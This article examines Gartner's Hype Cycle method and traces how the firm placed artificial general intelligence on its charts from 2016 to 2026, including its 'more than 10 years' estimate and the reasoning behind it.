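# Gartner's "more than 10 years" estimate for artificial general intelligence, from 2018 to 2026

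## What does "more than 10 years" mean on a Gartner Hype Cycle?

The Hype Cycle is a yearly chart from Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, that places technologies on a curve of rising, falling and recovering expectations. For each technology, Gartner also estimates the years until mainstream adoption, and its longest estimate is "more than 10 years". It has given that estimate several times to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine intelligence able to do any intellectual task a human can. The estimate refers to when AGI would reach mainstream adoption, which would come later than when it first exists.

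The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first Hype Cycle in 1995. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of the chart, traces the idea to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is useful to an IT department. Gartner now produces more than 100 Hype Cycles a year, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, which reproduces some of the firm's explanatory text. Two of them are relevant to AGI. The Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies (the Emerging Technologies chart) draws on all fields, and the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence (the AI chart) covers only AI techniques. Gartner (2025) says it selects the entries for the Emerging Technologies chart from about 2,000 technologies and frameworks that its analysts profile each year.

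Gartner reserves its full research for paying clients. Other readers rely on press releases, published images of the charts, news reports and reprints that technology vendors license to give away. One reprint, *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024), carries the branding of the software company VMware and includes the appendix where Gartner defines its terms.

### The curve and the symbols

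The curve has five phases. The first is the Innovation Trigger, when a breakthrough, demonstration or product launch attracts interest from the press and the industry, typically before anyone can buy a usable product. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, a few projects succeed publicly, but more fail. In the Trough of Disillusionment, the technology disappoints and press interest fades. On the Slope of Enlightenment, a wider range of organisations learn by experimenting what the technology is good for. On the Plateau of Productivity, its benefits are established and adoption begins to grow fast.

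The vertical axis measures expectations. Gartner called it "visibility" until 2009, but changed the label because a technology in the trough can be highly visible due to bad press, according to the method text on CIO Wiki. The horizontal axis is labelled "time", which is slightly misleading. A single technology moves from left to right over the years, but most Hype Cycles show many technologies on one date. These technologies move at different speeds, so a given distance along the curve doesn't represent a fixed number of years.

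Each entry therefore needs a separate symbol. *3D printing in the context of Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics education* (2020) describes coloured circles and a triangle that mark four ranges of time to the plateau: under 2 years, 2 to 5 years, 5 to 10 years, and "more than 10 ...". A fifth category, "obsolete before plateau", covers technologies that Gartner expects to fail in the market or lose to a competitor. Gerard quotes this category from Gartner's 2018 guide to the method.

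Gartner can expect a technology early on the curve to reach the plateau sooner than one further along. On the 2024 AI chart, embodied AI (AI trained together with the physical or virtual body it acts through) was near the start of the curve, with under 1% of its target audience using it, yet Gartner put it 2 to 5 years from mainstream adoption. Autonomous vehicles were already on the Slope of Enlightenment, and Gartner gave them 5 to 10 years.

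*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, an early Gartner guide (Linden and Fenn, 2003), says that analysts agree on a technology's position by consensus. In the first part of the curve, they go more by the level of hype than by the technology's maturity, because little is yet known about its maturity. Gartner gauges hype from stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. These are reasonable measures of market excitement but much weaker evidence of how many years a technology needs, and neither source includes a rule for estimating those years from the level of hype.

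### Adoption, not invention

The same 2024 reprint includes Gartner's priority matrix, a table that sorts technologies by expected benefit and "Years to Mainstream Adoption". AGI is in the column for more than 10 years. Gartner defines years to mainstream adoption as the time an innovation needs to reach the Plateau of Productivity. It says about 20% of the target audience "has adopted or is adopting" a technology as it enters that phase. Computer vision, which was entering the plateau in 2024, had a market penetration of 20% to 50%.

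The threshold was higher in 2003, when Linden and Fenn put it at about 30%, so an estimate from that period referred to a later milestone than the same estimate does today.

Technologies that already exist can thus be "more than 10 years" away. Gartner's July 2014 chart for 3D printing gave this estimate for classroom 3D printing, although schools could already buy 3D printers. *3D printing in the context of Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics education* disagreed with the estimate, at least for American colleges, over how quickly teachers would adopt the machines. According to Linden and Fenn, an earlier technology, object-oriented programming, took 10 to 15 years to move from universities and research organisations into mainstream software development, partly because programmers lacked the skills.

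For a technology that does not yet exist, the estimate adds together two waits: the time until somebody builds it, and the time from then until a fifth of its intended users have taken it up. Write *I* for the first and *D* for the second. "More than 10 years" then means

*I* + *D* > 10,

and it constrains *I* only as far as one knows *D*. Linden and Fenn distinguished three speeds at which technologies pass through the Hype Cycle, and these can serve as rough values for *D*. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, took two to four years. If a new invention spread like that, the estimate would imply that nobody builds it for at least six years. "Normal" technologies took five to eight years, which brings the earliest date of invention down to somewhere between two and five years from now. "Long-fuse" technologies took one or two decades, and for these the estimate is compatible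 with an invention tomorrow, or last year.

In 2003, the guide gave artificial intelligence as one example of a long fuse, listing it among technologies that seem to be "perpetually emerging" and that attract a science-fiction kind of fascination well ahead of what they can do. Gartner's figures for the usual length of the cycle vary, though. On the public page for the Chinese edition of its 2025 AI chart, *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the firm writes that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle. Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst and Fenn's co-author on a book about the method, told The Irish Times that cycles can last anywhere from 10 to 30 years. Anyone who wants to work back from Gartner's adoption estimate to a date of invention has to choose among these figures, and the resulting date depends mostly on that choice.

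### A range with only one end

The four ranges differ in what it would take to refute them.

| Years to plateau | Wrong if mainstream adoption comes early? | Wrong if it comes late? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 years | No | Yes, after year 2 |
| 2 to 5 years | Yes, before year 2 | Yes, after year 5 |
| 5 to 10 years | Yes, before year 5 | Yes, after year 10 |
| More than 10 years | Yes, before year 10 | No |

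Gartner's "more than 10 years" estimate is wrong only if a technology reaches mainstream adoption within ten years. Suppose a laboratory builds the first working version in year 8, and a fifth of the target audience is using it by year 14. The estimate would be correct, as it would be if adoption came in year 11 or year 90. The estimate therefore does not imply that the technology will not exist for a decade, or that it is a remote fantasy.

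Gartner has a separate category for innovations that will not reach the plateau, so the choice of "more than 10 years" suggests that its analysts expect the technology to get there eventually, even though the phrase could literally include "never". Because they don't say by when, no evidence can ever count against that expectation.

The symbol also doesn't indicate probability. One analyst might think there is a 55% chance that adoption will take more than ten years, another might think there is a 99% chance, and both could choose the same symbol. If adoption then came in year 9, the first analyst would have made an ordinary error and the second a serious one, but the chart would not show the difference. Technologies without products pose a further problem, because someone has to define the target audience before anyone can measure whether 20% of it has adopted the technology.

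Repetition makes the estimate look steadier than it is, because each chart counts ten years from its own date. The symbol rules out mainstream adoption before 2010 on a chart from 2000, and before 2026 on a chart from 2016. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) reprints a passage by Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who reviewed more than two decades of the Emerging Technologies chart. He lists quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces among technologies that keep receding into the future, and says that quantum computing was more than a decade away as early as 2000 and probably still was. The 2000 estimate for quantum computing was correct, but it was nearly useless for telling a ten-year wait from a thirty-year one.

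### How well the charts have held up

Most outside tests of the Hype Cycle examine the shape of the curve and where technologies are placed on it, and only indirectly the years to plateau. The best-known critique is *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010), which tracks 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaic generation and a process that turns coal into gas before burning it), Steinert and Leifer compared Gartner's account with the number of news articles and searches. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and asked Gartner to base it on a mathematical model.

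Three technologies are a small sample, and seven years of charts cannot show whether a longer estimate was right. The criticism of Gartner's method still applies to its estimates, because outsiders cannot reproduce the firm's results without an explicit model. Martin Steinert returned to the subject with Ozgur Dedehayir in *The hype cycle model* (2016). They searched Gartner's own technology databases for signs of the cycle and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports.

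Mullany's review is broader and less formal. He wrote it after looking for a retrospective of the charts and finding nothing useful, according to his opening, reproduced in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He concluded, in a line Gerard quotes, that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He argued that people think otherwise because they remember old predictions as better than they were, and because successful technologies are easier to remember than failed ones. His own firm, Icon Ventures, answers the question of how the predictions held up with "Not that well" in its *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*.

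Many entries do not stay on the charts long enough for anyone to check them. Of more than 250 technologies on the charts over two decades, around 65 appeared only once, according to CIO Wiki. Others first appear late. Gerard notes that smartphones appeared on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2006 without having passed through the peak on any earlier chart.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) reports a more favourable result, a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja which found that most of 151 emerging technologies went through all five phases. *The Economist* came to nearly the opposite view in August 2024. It traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. The choice of technologies probably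 matters a great deal here, because a sample of survivors will make the curve look more accurate than it is. Even a good fit might mean less than it seems to. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can produce the rise, fall and recovery of expectations, whatever the state of the technology.

This weakens one reason for believing a "more than 10 years" estimate, the assumption that Gartner derives it from a tested model of how technologies mature. It doesn't refute any particular estimate.

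Gartner presents the chart as a guide to timing investments. It writes that clients use the Emerging Technologies chart to decide when to exploit a technology, given their appetite for risk and their ability to handle unproven products. According to the public page for the 2025 AI chart, a Hype Cycle should help a company avoid adopting a technology too early or too late, giving up on it too soon, or hanging on to it too long. In the small print of the same page, Gartner describes its publications as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact".

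An estimate with no upper end is quite sensible for that purpose. A company planning its technology budget for the next few years wants to know whether it can leave something out, and the answer is the same whether mainstream use is 12 or 40 years away. The company would be hurt if mainstream use came within 10 years, which is also the only outcome that can prove the estimate wrong. But the 20% threshold is a poor guide for anyone concerned about the first working system or the first few firms to own one, since under Gartner's definitions both can come years before the plateau.

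## Where did Gartner place AGI from 2018 to 2020, and why?

Gartner included AGI on its AI chart in 2018, 2019 and 2020. It included AGI on its broader Emerging Technologies chart in 2018 but not in 2019 or 2020, so the common summary that AGI was on both charts in all three years is wrong. Gartner dropped AGI from the broader chart when it changed its rule for choosing technologies, and nothing in its public statements suggests that it had changed its mind about AGI.

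### The Emerging Technologies chart

AGI was on this chart in 2016 under another name. Gartner added "General Purpose Machine Intelligence" to the Innovation Trigger that year with an estimate of more than 10 years, according to The Digital Speaker's *Why the 2016 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies is all about Data* (2016), which notes that the idea is also called artificial general intelligence. Analytics India Magazine (2016) and BigDATAwire's *‘Smart Machines’ Top the Hype Cycle, Gartner Says* (2016) also report that the entry was new. Gartner (2016) didn't mention it in the text of its press release, so a technology can be on the chart without appearing in the release.

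A year later, Gartner (2017) adopted the name "Artificial General Intelligence", listing it under the theme "AI Everywhere". Datanami (2017), a trade publication since renamed BigDATAwire, counts AGI among that year's additions, though little beyond the name was new. According to City A.M.'s *Gartner Hype Cycle 2017* (2017), AGI was still in the early innovation stage and more than a decade away. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI, was at the peak of the same chart, with an estimate of two to five years.

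Gartner (2018) listed AGI again, this time under "Democratized AI". The heading was an odd one for AGI, because Gartner described a trend in which AI would be "virtually everywhere" over the next 10 years and available to the masses, while City A.M.'s *Flying cars, AI and blockchain* (2018) described AGI as "just getting started". Neither source gives a number of years for AGI, but Gartner used "more than 10 years" in 2016, 2017 and 2024, so a shorter estimate in 2018 is very unlikely.

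AGI was not among the 29 technologies that Gartner (2019) announced the following August. This release is good evidence of the omission because it names every entry. Its lists add up to 29 if levels 4 and 5 of autonomous driving count separately. Gartner said it had refocused the chart on technologies it had not highlighted in earlier editions. It therefore retired most of the 2018 entries, but said this did not mean they "have ceased to be important".

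The other changes that year support this explanation, since a long wait for adoption was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for removal. Deep neural nets and virtual assistants, which Gartner expected to be mainstream within two to five years, left the chart with AGI, as did quantum computing. Flying autonomous vehicles and artificial tissue stayed, although Mangles (2018), in *Gartner Hype Cycle 2018*, describes both as 10 or more years from wide adoption.

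Gartner (2020) named all 30 technologies on the next edition, and AGI was again not among them. Turnover remained high, and Datanami's *Gartner Gets Hyped for Emerging Tech* (2020) counted 22 entries that had been dropped since the previous year.

### The AI chart

Gartner made no such cuts to the AI chart. *IS AI OVERHYPED ?*, a user's post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, lists the 2018 edition's entries by phase. It places AGI in the group "On the Rise", which corresponds to the Innovation Trigger, but gives no years to plateau.

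AGI was almost certainly on Gartner's 2019 Hype Cycle for AI, though this has to be inferred from two lists. Software Strategies Blog's *What's New In Gartner's Hype Cycle For AI, 2019* (2019) lists the nine entries that Gartner had removed or reassigned since 2018, and AGI is not among them. AGI was on the 2020 chart, but not as one of that year's five new entrants, which Goasduff's *2 Megatrends Dominate the Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2020* (2020), an article on Gartner's own site, gives as small data, generative AI, composite AI, responsible AI and things as customers. These lists don't show which phase AGI was in in 2019. The blog doesn't include AGI among that year's Innovation Trigger technologies, but it also omits AI governance and neuromorphic hardware, which were "On the Rise" in 2018 and which Gartner had not removed, so its list is probably incomplete.

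*What's New In Gartner's Hype Cycle For AI, 2020* (Software Strategies Blog, 2020) relays Gartner's advice about AGI, so AGI was clearly on that year's Hype Cycle.

| Year | Chart | AGI listed? | Phase | Years to plateau | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Emerging Technologies | Yes, as "General Purpose Machine Intelligence" | Innovation Trigger | More than 10 | The Digital Speaker (blog) |
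| 2017 | Emerging Technologies | Yes | Innovation Trigger | More than 10 | Gartner (release) for the listing; City A.M. (press) for the rest |
| 2018 | Emerging Technologies | Yes | Innovation Trigger | Not stated | Gartner (release); City A.M. (press) |
| 2018 | AI | Yes | Innovation Trigger | Not stated | Futurium (user post) |
| 2019 | Emerging Technologies | No | – | – | Gartner (release) |
| 2019 | AI | Yes, by inference | Not stated | Not stated | Software Strategies Blog; Goasduff (Gartner article) |
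| 2020 | Emerging Technologies | No | – | – | Gartner (release) |
| 2020 | AI | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Software Strategies Blog |

"Not stated" means that the sources in that row do not give the figure or phase in words. The written accounts for 2018 to 2020 show that AGI was listed, but the figure of more than 10 years is inferred from the editions before and after.

### Gartner's reasons

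Gartner gives its reasoning for each entry on the chart in an innovation profile, a page of text that it sells to clients. Its 2017 and 2018 press releases only list AGI by name.

In 2016, Van Rijmenam wrote that general-purpose intelligence would probably take much longer than software built for a single task because it needs extreme amounts of computing power and near-endless data. This seems to be his own interpretation, not Gartner's. In its release that year, Gartner cited the same two factors as grounds for optimism about AI in general, saying they would make smart machines the most disruptive class of technologies over the next decade.

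According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner's view in 2020 was that AGI was not commercially viable and that there was a lot of hype around it. Gartner advised companies to ignore vendors who claimed to have commercial-grade AGI products or platforms ready, and to choose narrower technologies from the chart that had already proven their financial value. For the near term, it recommended work on language processing, machine learning, chatbots and computer vision.

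A second account, babelforce's *7 lessons from Gartner's AI hype cycle 2020* (2020), makes the same main points and compares waiting for AGI to giving up driverless cars in the hope that somebody invents teleportation. The comparison seems to be babelforce's own. The company sold customer-service automation, so it had a commercial interest in narrower uses of AI.

This was sound advice for a buyer in 2020, when nobody had an AGI product to sell. It also fits AGI's early position on the curve, but it does much less to explain the estimate of more than 10 years. A technology can lack commercial viability today and have it in three years, as was roughly the case for generative AI, a new entry on the same 2020 chart. A company that strictly applied the test of proven financial value would have passed over generative AI along with AGI.

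### How the other AI estimates turned out

Gartner's AGI estimate doesn't show how well Gartner forecasts. Its estimates for other AI technologies from the same years offer a rough test, though often the only available measure of the outcome is a later Gartner chart.

In 2018, Gartner expected two technologies to reach mainstream adoption in two to five years, or between August 2020 and August 2023. The estimate for one of them, deep neural nets, looks about right. Gartner retired the entry in 2019, so the estimate can't be checked directly. But according to Software Strategies Blog, adoption of GPU accelerators, the chips used to train such networks, rose from 5–20% in 2019 to 20–50% in 2020. Computer vision, which relies heavily on deep neural nets, was entering the plateau by 2024.

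The estimate for virtual assistants is harder to judge because the technology changed. In 2018 the term meant products such as Alexa and Siri. Gartner moved the entry to a separate chart for language technologies in 2020 and dropped wireless speakers with built-in assistants from all its charts. Chatbots, a related technology, had reached a penetration of 20–50% by then, at the early end of the window. But Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) describes virtual assistants built on generative AI as due to reach the plateau "soon". The 2018 estimate was therefore either correct or several years too short, depending on whether products such as Alexa and Siri count as the technology Gartner had in mind.

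Gartner's 2018 AI chart put chatbots in the same "On the Rise" group as AGI, and within two years at least a fifth of the market for chatbots had adopted them.

Autonomous driving is the closest parallel to AGI, as another much-publicised technology with a long estimate, but accounts of its 2018 figure differ. City A.M. reports that autonomous driving in its current form would need more than a decade to become as mature as smartphones. In BigDATAwire's *Gartner Sees AI Democratized in Latest ‘Hype Cycle’* (2018), the Gartner analyst Mike Walker puts fully self-driving cars "at least five to 10 years out". *Hype vs reality* (Gong, 2018) reports that Phil Todd, a Gartner executive who presented the separate AI chart in Shanghai that year, expected people to be riding in autonomous vehicles a decade later. The accounts may differ partly because Gartner grouped level 4 cars, which drive themselves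 within set areas or conditions, with level 5 cars, which can do so anywhere.

As City A.M. reads it, the estimate is holding up, because in 2024 Gartner still placed autonomous vehicles 5 to 10 years from mainstream adoption, which means 2029 at the earliest. By the same reading, Gartner's 2015 estimate of 5 to 10 years for autonomous vehicles failed. Gartner lengthened it to more than 10 years in 2016, as Analytics India Magazine noted at the time. The timeline for smart robots has also slipped. Gong lists them among the technologies that might need another five years as of 2018, and Gartner put them 5 to 10 years away in the priority matrix of its 2024 AI chart.

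Gartner saw generative AI's possibilities early but then stopped paying attention to it at the wrong time. Its analyst Brian Burke told CIO Dive (2019) that generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique in which two neural networks train against each other, might let computers produce entirely new things, and he gave marketing copy as a business use. Generative AI joined both charts in 2020. Gartner (2021) named it a key technology to watch. In August 2021, Gartner estimated that it would reach the plateau in two to five years, according to a CIO Dive article reposted by CompTIA (2021).

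Gartner then left generative AI off the 2022 Emerging Technologies chart. That edition focused on NFTs, digital humans and the metaverse instead, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Generative AI returned to the chart in 2023, close to the Peak of Inflated Expectations, and by August 2024 it was past the peak and about to enter the trough. BigDATAwire doesn't explain the 2022 omission. Gartner's 2019 selection rule is a plausible explanation, since generative AI had already appeared twice by 2022 and Gartner wanted the chart to introduce new technologies. If so, the same rule removed both AGI and generative AI.

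In 2023, Gartner published two different estimates for generative AI. Its Emerging Technologies chart gave two to five years, according to Neowin's *Generative AI has reached the peak of inflated expectations*. Its AI chart gave five to 10, a figure MarTech asked Gartner analyst Afraz Jaffri about in *What does the future hold for genAI?* A year later, the AI chart also gave two to five years. Gartner's analysts thus disagreed by a full category in 2023 about software that the public was already using, for which they had far more evidence than anyone has about AGI.

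Gartner's 2026 page suggests that the 2023 estimate of five to 10 years was too long. That estimate meant generative AI applications would reach the plateau no earlier than 2028, but Gartner now expects them to reach it soon. The 2021 estimate, which covered the period to August 2026, was if anything slightly too short.

Gartner was too hopeful about cars and probably about robots, and for a year, on one chart, too cautious about generative AI. Only too much caution could make "more than 10 years" wrong for AGI, and the one long estimate here that can be checked, for autonomous driving, has not proved too cautious. That is weak reassurance, because cars need factories, regulators and years of road testing, whereas generative AI went from its first listing to the peak in three years because anyone with a browser could try it. AGI delivered as software might spread more like generative AI.

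Even so, generative AI had not quite reached Gartner's plateau six years after it first appeared on the charts. Its sudden success cast far more doubt on Gartner's choice of which technologies to chart than on the firm's estimate of when a fifth of the market would be using generative AI.

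## How did Gartner treat AGI after ChatGPT?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Gartner changed its view of how much people expected from AGI but, as far as its public figures show, not of how long AGI would take. Gartner placed AGI just short of the Peak of Inflated Expectations on its 2024 AI chart, and further back than a year earlier on its 2025 Emerging Technologies chart. Both charts gave an estimate of more than 10 years. Late in 2025, Gartner made the stronger claim that AGI would not even exist for at least a decade.

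AGI was on Gartner's AI chart in 2020 and again in 2023, so it probably stayed there in between, but public accounts don't establish its position or Gartner's estimate for 2021 and 2022.

In August 2023, with generative AI at the peak of its AI Hype Cycle, Gartner divided the chart's entries into technologies that generative AI would fuel and technologies that would fuel generative AI. *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2023 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Perri, 2023), an article on Gartner's own site, lists AGI in the first group but gives no number of years for it. The grouping implies that Gartner thought generative AI would help develop AGI, but not that generative AI would be enough to achieve it.

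### The 2024 profile

Gartner's fullest public statement of its reasons is the innovation profile that its analyst Pieter den Hamer wrote for the June 2024 AI chart. In the reprint, Gartner rates AGI's benefit as transformational, its maturity as "embryonic" and its market penetration as less than 1% of the target audience. The last figure is the lowest band, since nobody can have adopted a technology that den Hamer calls "currently hypothetical". Like most of the other profiles, this one ends with a list of sample vendors: Aigo, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four years earlier, Gartner had told clients to ignore vendors who claimed to have AGI ready to sell.

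The profiles follow the order of the curve, and AGI's is the last one before the peak. Just behind it is composite AI, which combines several AI techniques in one system. Gartner put composite AI at 20% to 50% penetration and less than two years from mainstream adoption, at the opposite end of the time scale from AGI.

Den Hamer lists five drivers, most of which are reasons for excitement about AGI more than reasons to expect it soon:

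- Generative AI has advanced quickly, largely because developers scaled up deep learning with huge amounts of data and computing power.
- Vendors discuss AGI openly and give the impression that it is within reach, though their definitions vary greatly.
- People like lofty goals. Den Hamer's example is flight, which began with attempts to copy birds and led to air travel.
- People tend to treat machines as human, and ChatGPT's humanlike answers have encouraged them.
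- Complex AI systems behave in ways that nobody programmed, so some people credit them with understanding.

These largely explain why AGI was so close to the peak, but the long wait must be due to the obstacles.

The technical obstacle is that current AI is unreliable, opaque and limited in its reasoning. Den Hamer traces these faults to the "intrinsically probabilistic approach of deep learning". He writes that more data or computing power for bigger models is "unlikely to resolve these issues, let alone to achieve AGI". He expects AGI to need other approaches alongside deep learning, such as knowledge graphs (databases of facts and the relations between them), teams of AI agents, simulation and causal models. He thinks it will probably also need approaches that nobody has invented yet.

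Another obstacle is that scientists don't agree on what intelligence or understanding is, so any claim to have built AGI would be hard to check. The last obstacle is social. AGI could bring job losses, an arms race and disputes over legal rights for machines, and den Hamer thinks a backlash could lead governments to ban or control it.

The technical obstacle would delay the invention of AGI, and a backlash would delay its adoption. The lack of an agreed definition would not clearly delay either, because it makes AGI hard to recognise rather than hard to build. Den Hamer's own example of flight counts against the idea that engineers must understand a natural ability before they can reproduce it. The estimate therefore rests mostly on the technical obstacle, but den Hamer never estimates how long that will take to overcome. He concludes only that AGI is unlikely "in the near future", which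 would fit an estimate of 5 to 10 years almost as well.

Gartner also put AGI on its Emerging Technologies chart that August, which brought the estimate into the press. Fudzilla's jocular *Artificial General Intelligence at least ten years away* (2024) compares Gartner's analysts to soothsayers. It puts AGI at least a decade away "if it ever happens" and adds that Gartner wondered whether the concept was worth researching. Neither remark follows from the symbol on the chart, which isn't the one for technologies that Gartner expects to fail, and den Hamer had advised clients to keep watching for breakthroughs that might point to AGI. Fudzilla also treats an estimate of mainstream adoption as an estimate of when AGI will arrive. It describes the chart as a selection of technologies that should deliver benefits within two to ten years, which doesn't fit an entry marked "more than 10 years".

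### Backwards on the curve in 2025

AGI appeared again on both 2025 charts, which Gartner (2026) reproduces in a Chinese-language brochure. Spotlight AR (2025) reports that AGI's estimate on the AI chart was more than 10 years and its maturity was still "embryonic". BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025) reports that AGI "slid backward on the curve" on the Emerging Technologies chart, with its estimate unchanged.

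BigDATAwire gives no reason for the slide. For a technology that has not yet reached the peak, a step back means only lower expectations. Gartner has moved other entries back too, including cloud AI services on the 2024 AI chart, after a wave of new services based on generative AI had capacity and reliability problems. One plausible cause of AGI's slide is that much of the excitement had shifted to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Agents first appeared on the chart in 2025, just short of the peak, with an estimate of two to five years.

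That year, Gartner shortened its estimate for "machine customers", software or devices that buy things on behalf of people or organisations, from more than 10 years to 5 to 10 years. A habit of leaving distant technologies alone therefore does not fully explain why Gartner kept its AGI estimate unchanged.

But the contrast is weaker than it looks. An analyst who thought in 2024 that machine customers were ten and a half years away could have moved them to the shorter range in 2025 simply because a year had passed. Machine customers also need no scientific breakthrough, and Den Hamer wrote in 2024 that they would come "with or without AGI". In its brochure, Gartner counts 3 billion connected business devices acting as customers in 2025 and forecasts 8 billion by 2030.

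### A change of definition

Gartner changed its definition of AGI between 2024 and 2025. In 2023 and 2024, it defined AGI as the intelligence of a machine that can do "any intellectual task that a human can perform". The 2025 definition, as Spotlight AR reports it, describes AGI as a machine's capability to match or surpass humans "across all cognitive tasks".

Much of this is rephrasing. "Any" and "all" mean the same thing here, and den Hamer's 2024 profile already required AGI to pursue goals at least as effectively as humans. The change from "intelligence" to "capability" is useful because one can test what a machine does without settling whether it understands anything. Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold*, an undated guide, gives the newer definition and adds that AGI must learn and adapt autonomously, in physical as well as virtual environments. A model that performed very well but stopped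 learning after training might have met the 2024 definition but would not meet this requirement.

By November 2025, Gartner defined AGI even more strictly. In *Emerging Technology Watch* (2026), a page of answers to clients' questions, Gartner writes that AGI requires AI to match "the skills of all people on all cognitive tasks". Read literally, this would require a machine to equal the best human chemist, the best translator and the best poker player, whereas the older wording could mean equalling one capable person.

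A stricter definition of AGI makes a long estimate easier to defend, but there is little sign that Gartner adopted one for that reason. Its webinar *Hype vs Reality*, recorded in August 2025, still used the older definition.

### Five perspectives and one prediction

*5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* describes five views of AGI and suggests what evidence would support each.

| View | Reasoning | What to watch for |
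|---|---|---|
| AGI is coming | AI is improving fast, investors have put in billions, and people hope AGI will solve problems such as climate change | Advances that exceed expectations, especially in systems that combine several AI techniques |
| AGI is impossible | Real intelligence needs a living body and is too complex to build | Fading hype, slower advances, a shift to new approaches |
| AGI is unpredictable | Intelligence is subjective and people keep redefining it, so AGI could take a form nobody foresees | Nothing definite, as people might recognise AGI only in retrospect |
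| AGI is irrelevant | Solving hard problems in one field matters more than ability across all of them | New kinds of problems from AGI-like systems, or an ever-longer timeline |
| AGI is a vision | AGI is valuable as a guiding ideal even if nobody reaches it | Companies of many kinds putting AGI in their mission statements |

Gartner doesn't choose between these views in the guide, which suits a company deciding how to talk about AGI but helps little in forecasting it. Some of the tests are also very loose. Mission statements would show that AGI is fashionable, and hype could fade for reasons unrelated to whether AGI is possible.

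In November 2025, Gartner predicted that AGI "will not materialize for at least a decade". It said AGI would probably need several breakthroughs beyond scaling current technologies, as den Hamer had argued the year before. It expected progress towards AGI by 2035, but not enough for AGI to be widely recognised as achieved.

This is a much stronger claim than the one on the charts, where Gartner says only that the wait for invention (*I*) plus the wait for adoption (*D*) exceeds 10 years. In the answer to clients, it puts *I* alone at 10 years or more. If a laboratory built AGI in 2032 and companies took until 2038 to adopt it, the 2025 charts would be right and the prediction wrong. Gartner could still use the phrase about wide recognition to defend the prediction, since people could argue for years over whether a given system qualifies.

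Along with this forecast, Gartner wrote that AGI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) both "should be avoided". It instead proposed "augmented collective intelligence", in which a network of specialised AI agents works alongside people. This preference is reasonable, but it is not evidence of when somebody will build AGI.

### The 2026 charts

The public record doesn't show whether AGI is on Gartner's AI chart or its Emerging Technologies chart for 2026. Gartner's October 1 summary of the AI chart doesn't mention AGI (Gartner, 2026), but this is weak evidence that the chart omits it, because the summary lists only a few entries. The full chart is available only to registered readers.

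Two other Gartner publications from 2026 also omit AGI. One is a Hype Cycle for agentic AI, dated April, where AGI wouldn't be expected. The other is Gartner's list of ten strategic technology trends for 2027, which *Gartner发布2027十大技术趋势* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives in full. Gartner didn't avoid exotic ideas in this list, which includes world models (AI models that simulate an environment) and "wetware as a service", but the list is meant for companies planning for 2027.

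| Year | Chart | AGI listed? | Position | Years to plateau | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Perri (Gartner article) |
| 2024 | AI | Yes | End of the Innovation Trigger | More than 10 | Gartner (licensed reprint) |
| 2024 | Emerging Technologies | Yes | Not stated | More than 10 | BigDATAwire and Fudzilla (press) |
| 2025 | AI | Yes | Not stated | More than 10 | Gartner (published chart) for the listing; Spotlight AR (summary) for the years |
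| 2025 | Emerging Technologies | Yes | Further back than in 2024 | More than 10 | Gartner (published chart) for the listing; BigDATAwire (press) for the rest |
| 2026 | AI | Not public | – | – | Gartner (summary) |
| 2026 | Emerging Technologies | Not public | – | – | – |

### Have Gartner's reasons held up?

Of den Hamer's 2024 criticisms, limited reasoning has held up least well. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The proof also settles two other central conjectures in mathematical analysis. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is hard to describe what still separates these systems from AGI as a general weakness in reasoning.

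It is less clear that this refutes his claim about data and computing power, because developers did more than build bigger versions of the 2024 models. BigDATAwire attributes the rush into AI agents to a new class of "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Some of the recent mathematics also used methods from den Hamer's list. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026) reports that a team of agents, guided by a human mathematician, produced Google DeepMind's December 2026 proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. OpenAI's proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by fixed logical rules. Gartner would probably call that composite AI.

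All these systems still have deep learning at their core, though, and reasoning models get much of their strength from spending more computing power on each problem. Whether den Hamer was right depends on whether reasoning models count as a new approach or as another way of scaling the old one, and his profile doesn't settle that. The profile's implied timing has held up less well than its literal claim, because developers found ways around the reasoning problem within about two years.

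In its October 2026 summary, Gartner singles out tools that detect "silent failures" and plausible but wrong outputs, and describes the market for them as immature. Gartner analysts Daryl Plummer and Kristin Moyer said at the company's annual symposium in September 2026 that neither AI nor its main developers were mature enough for business use, according to ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026).

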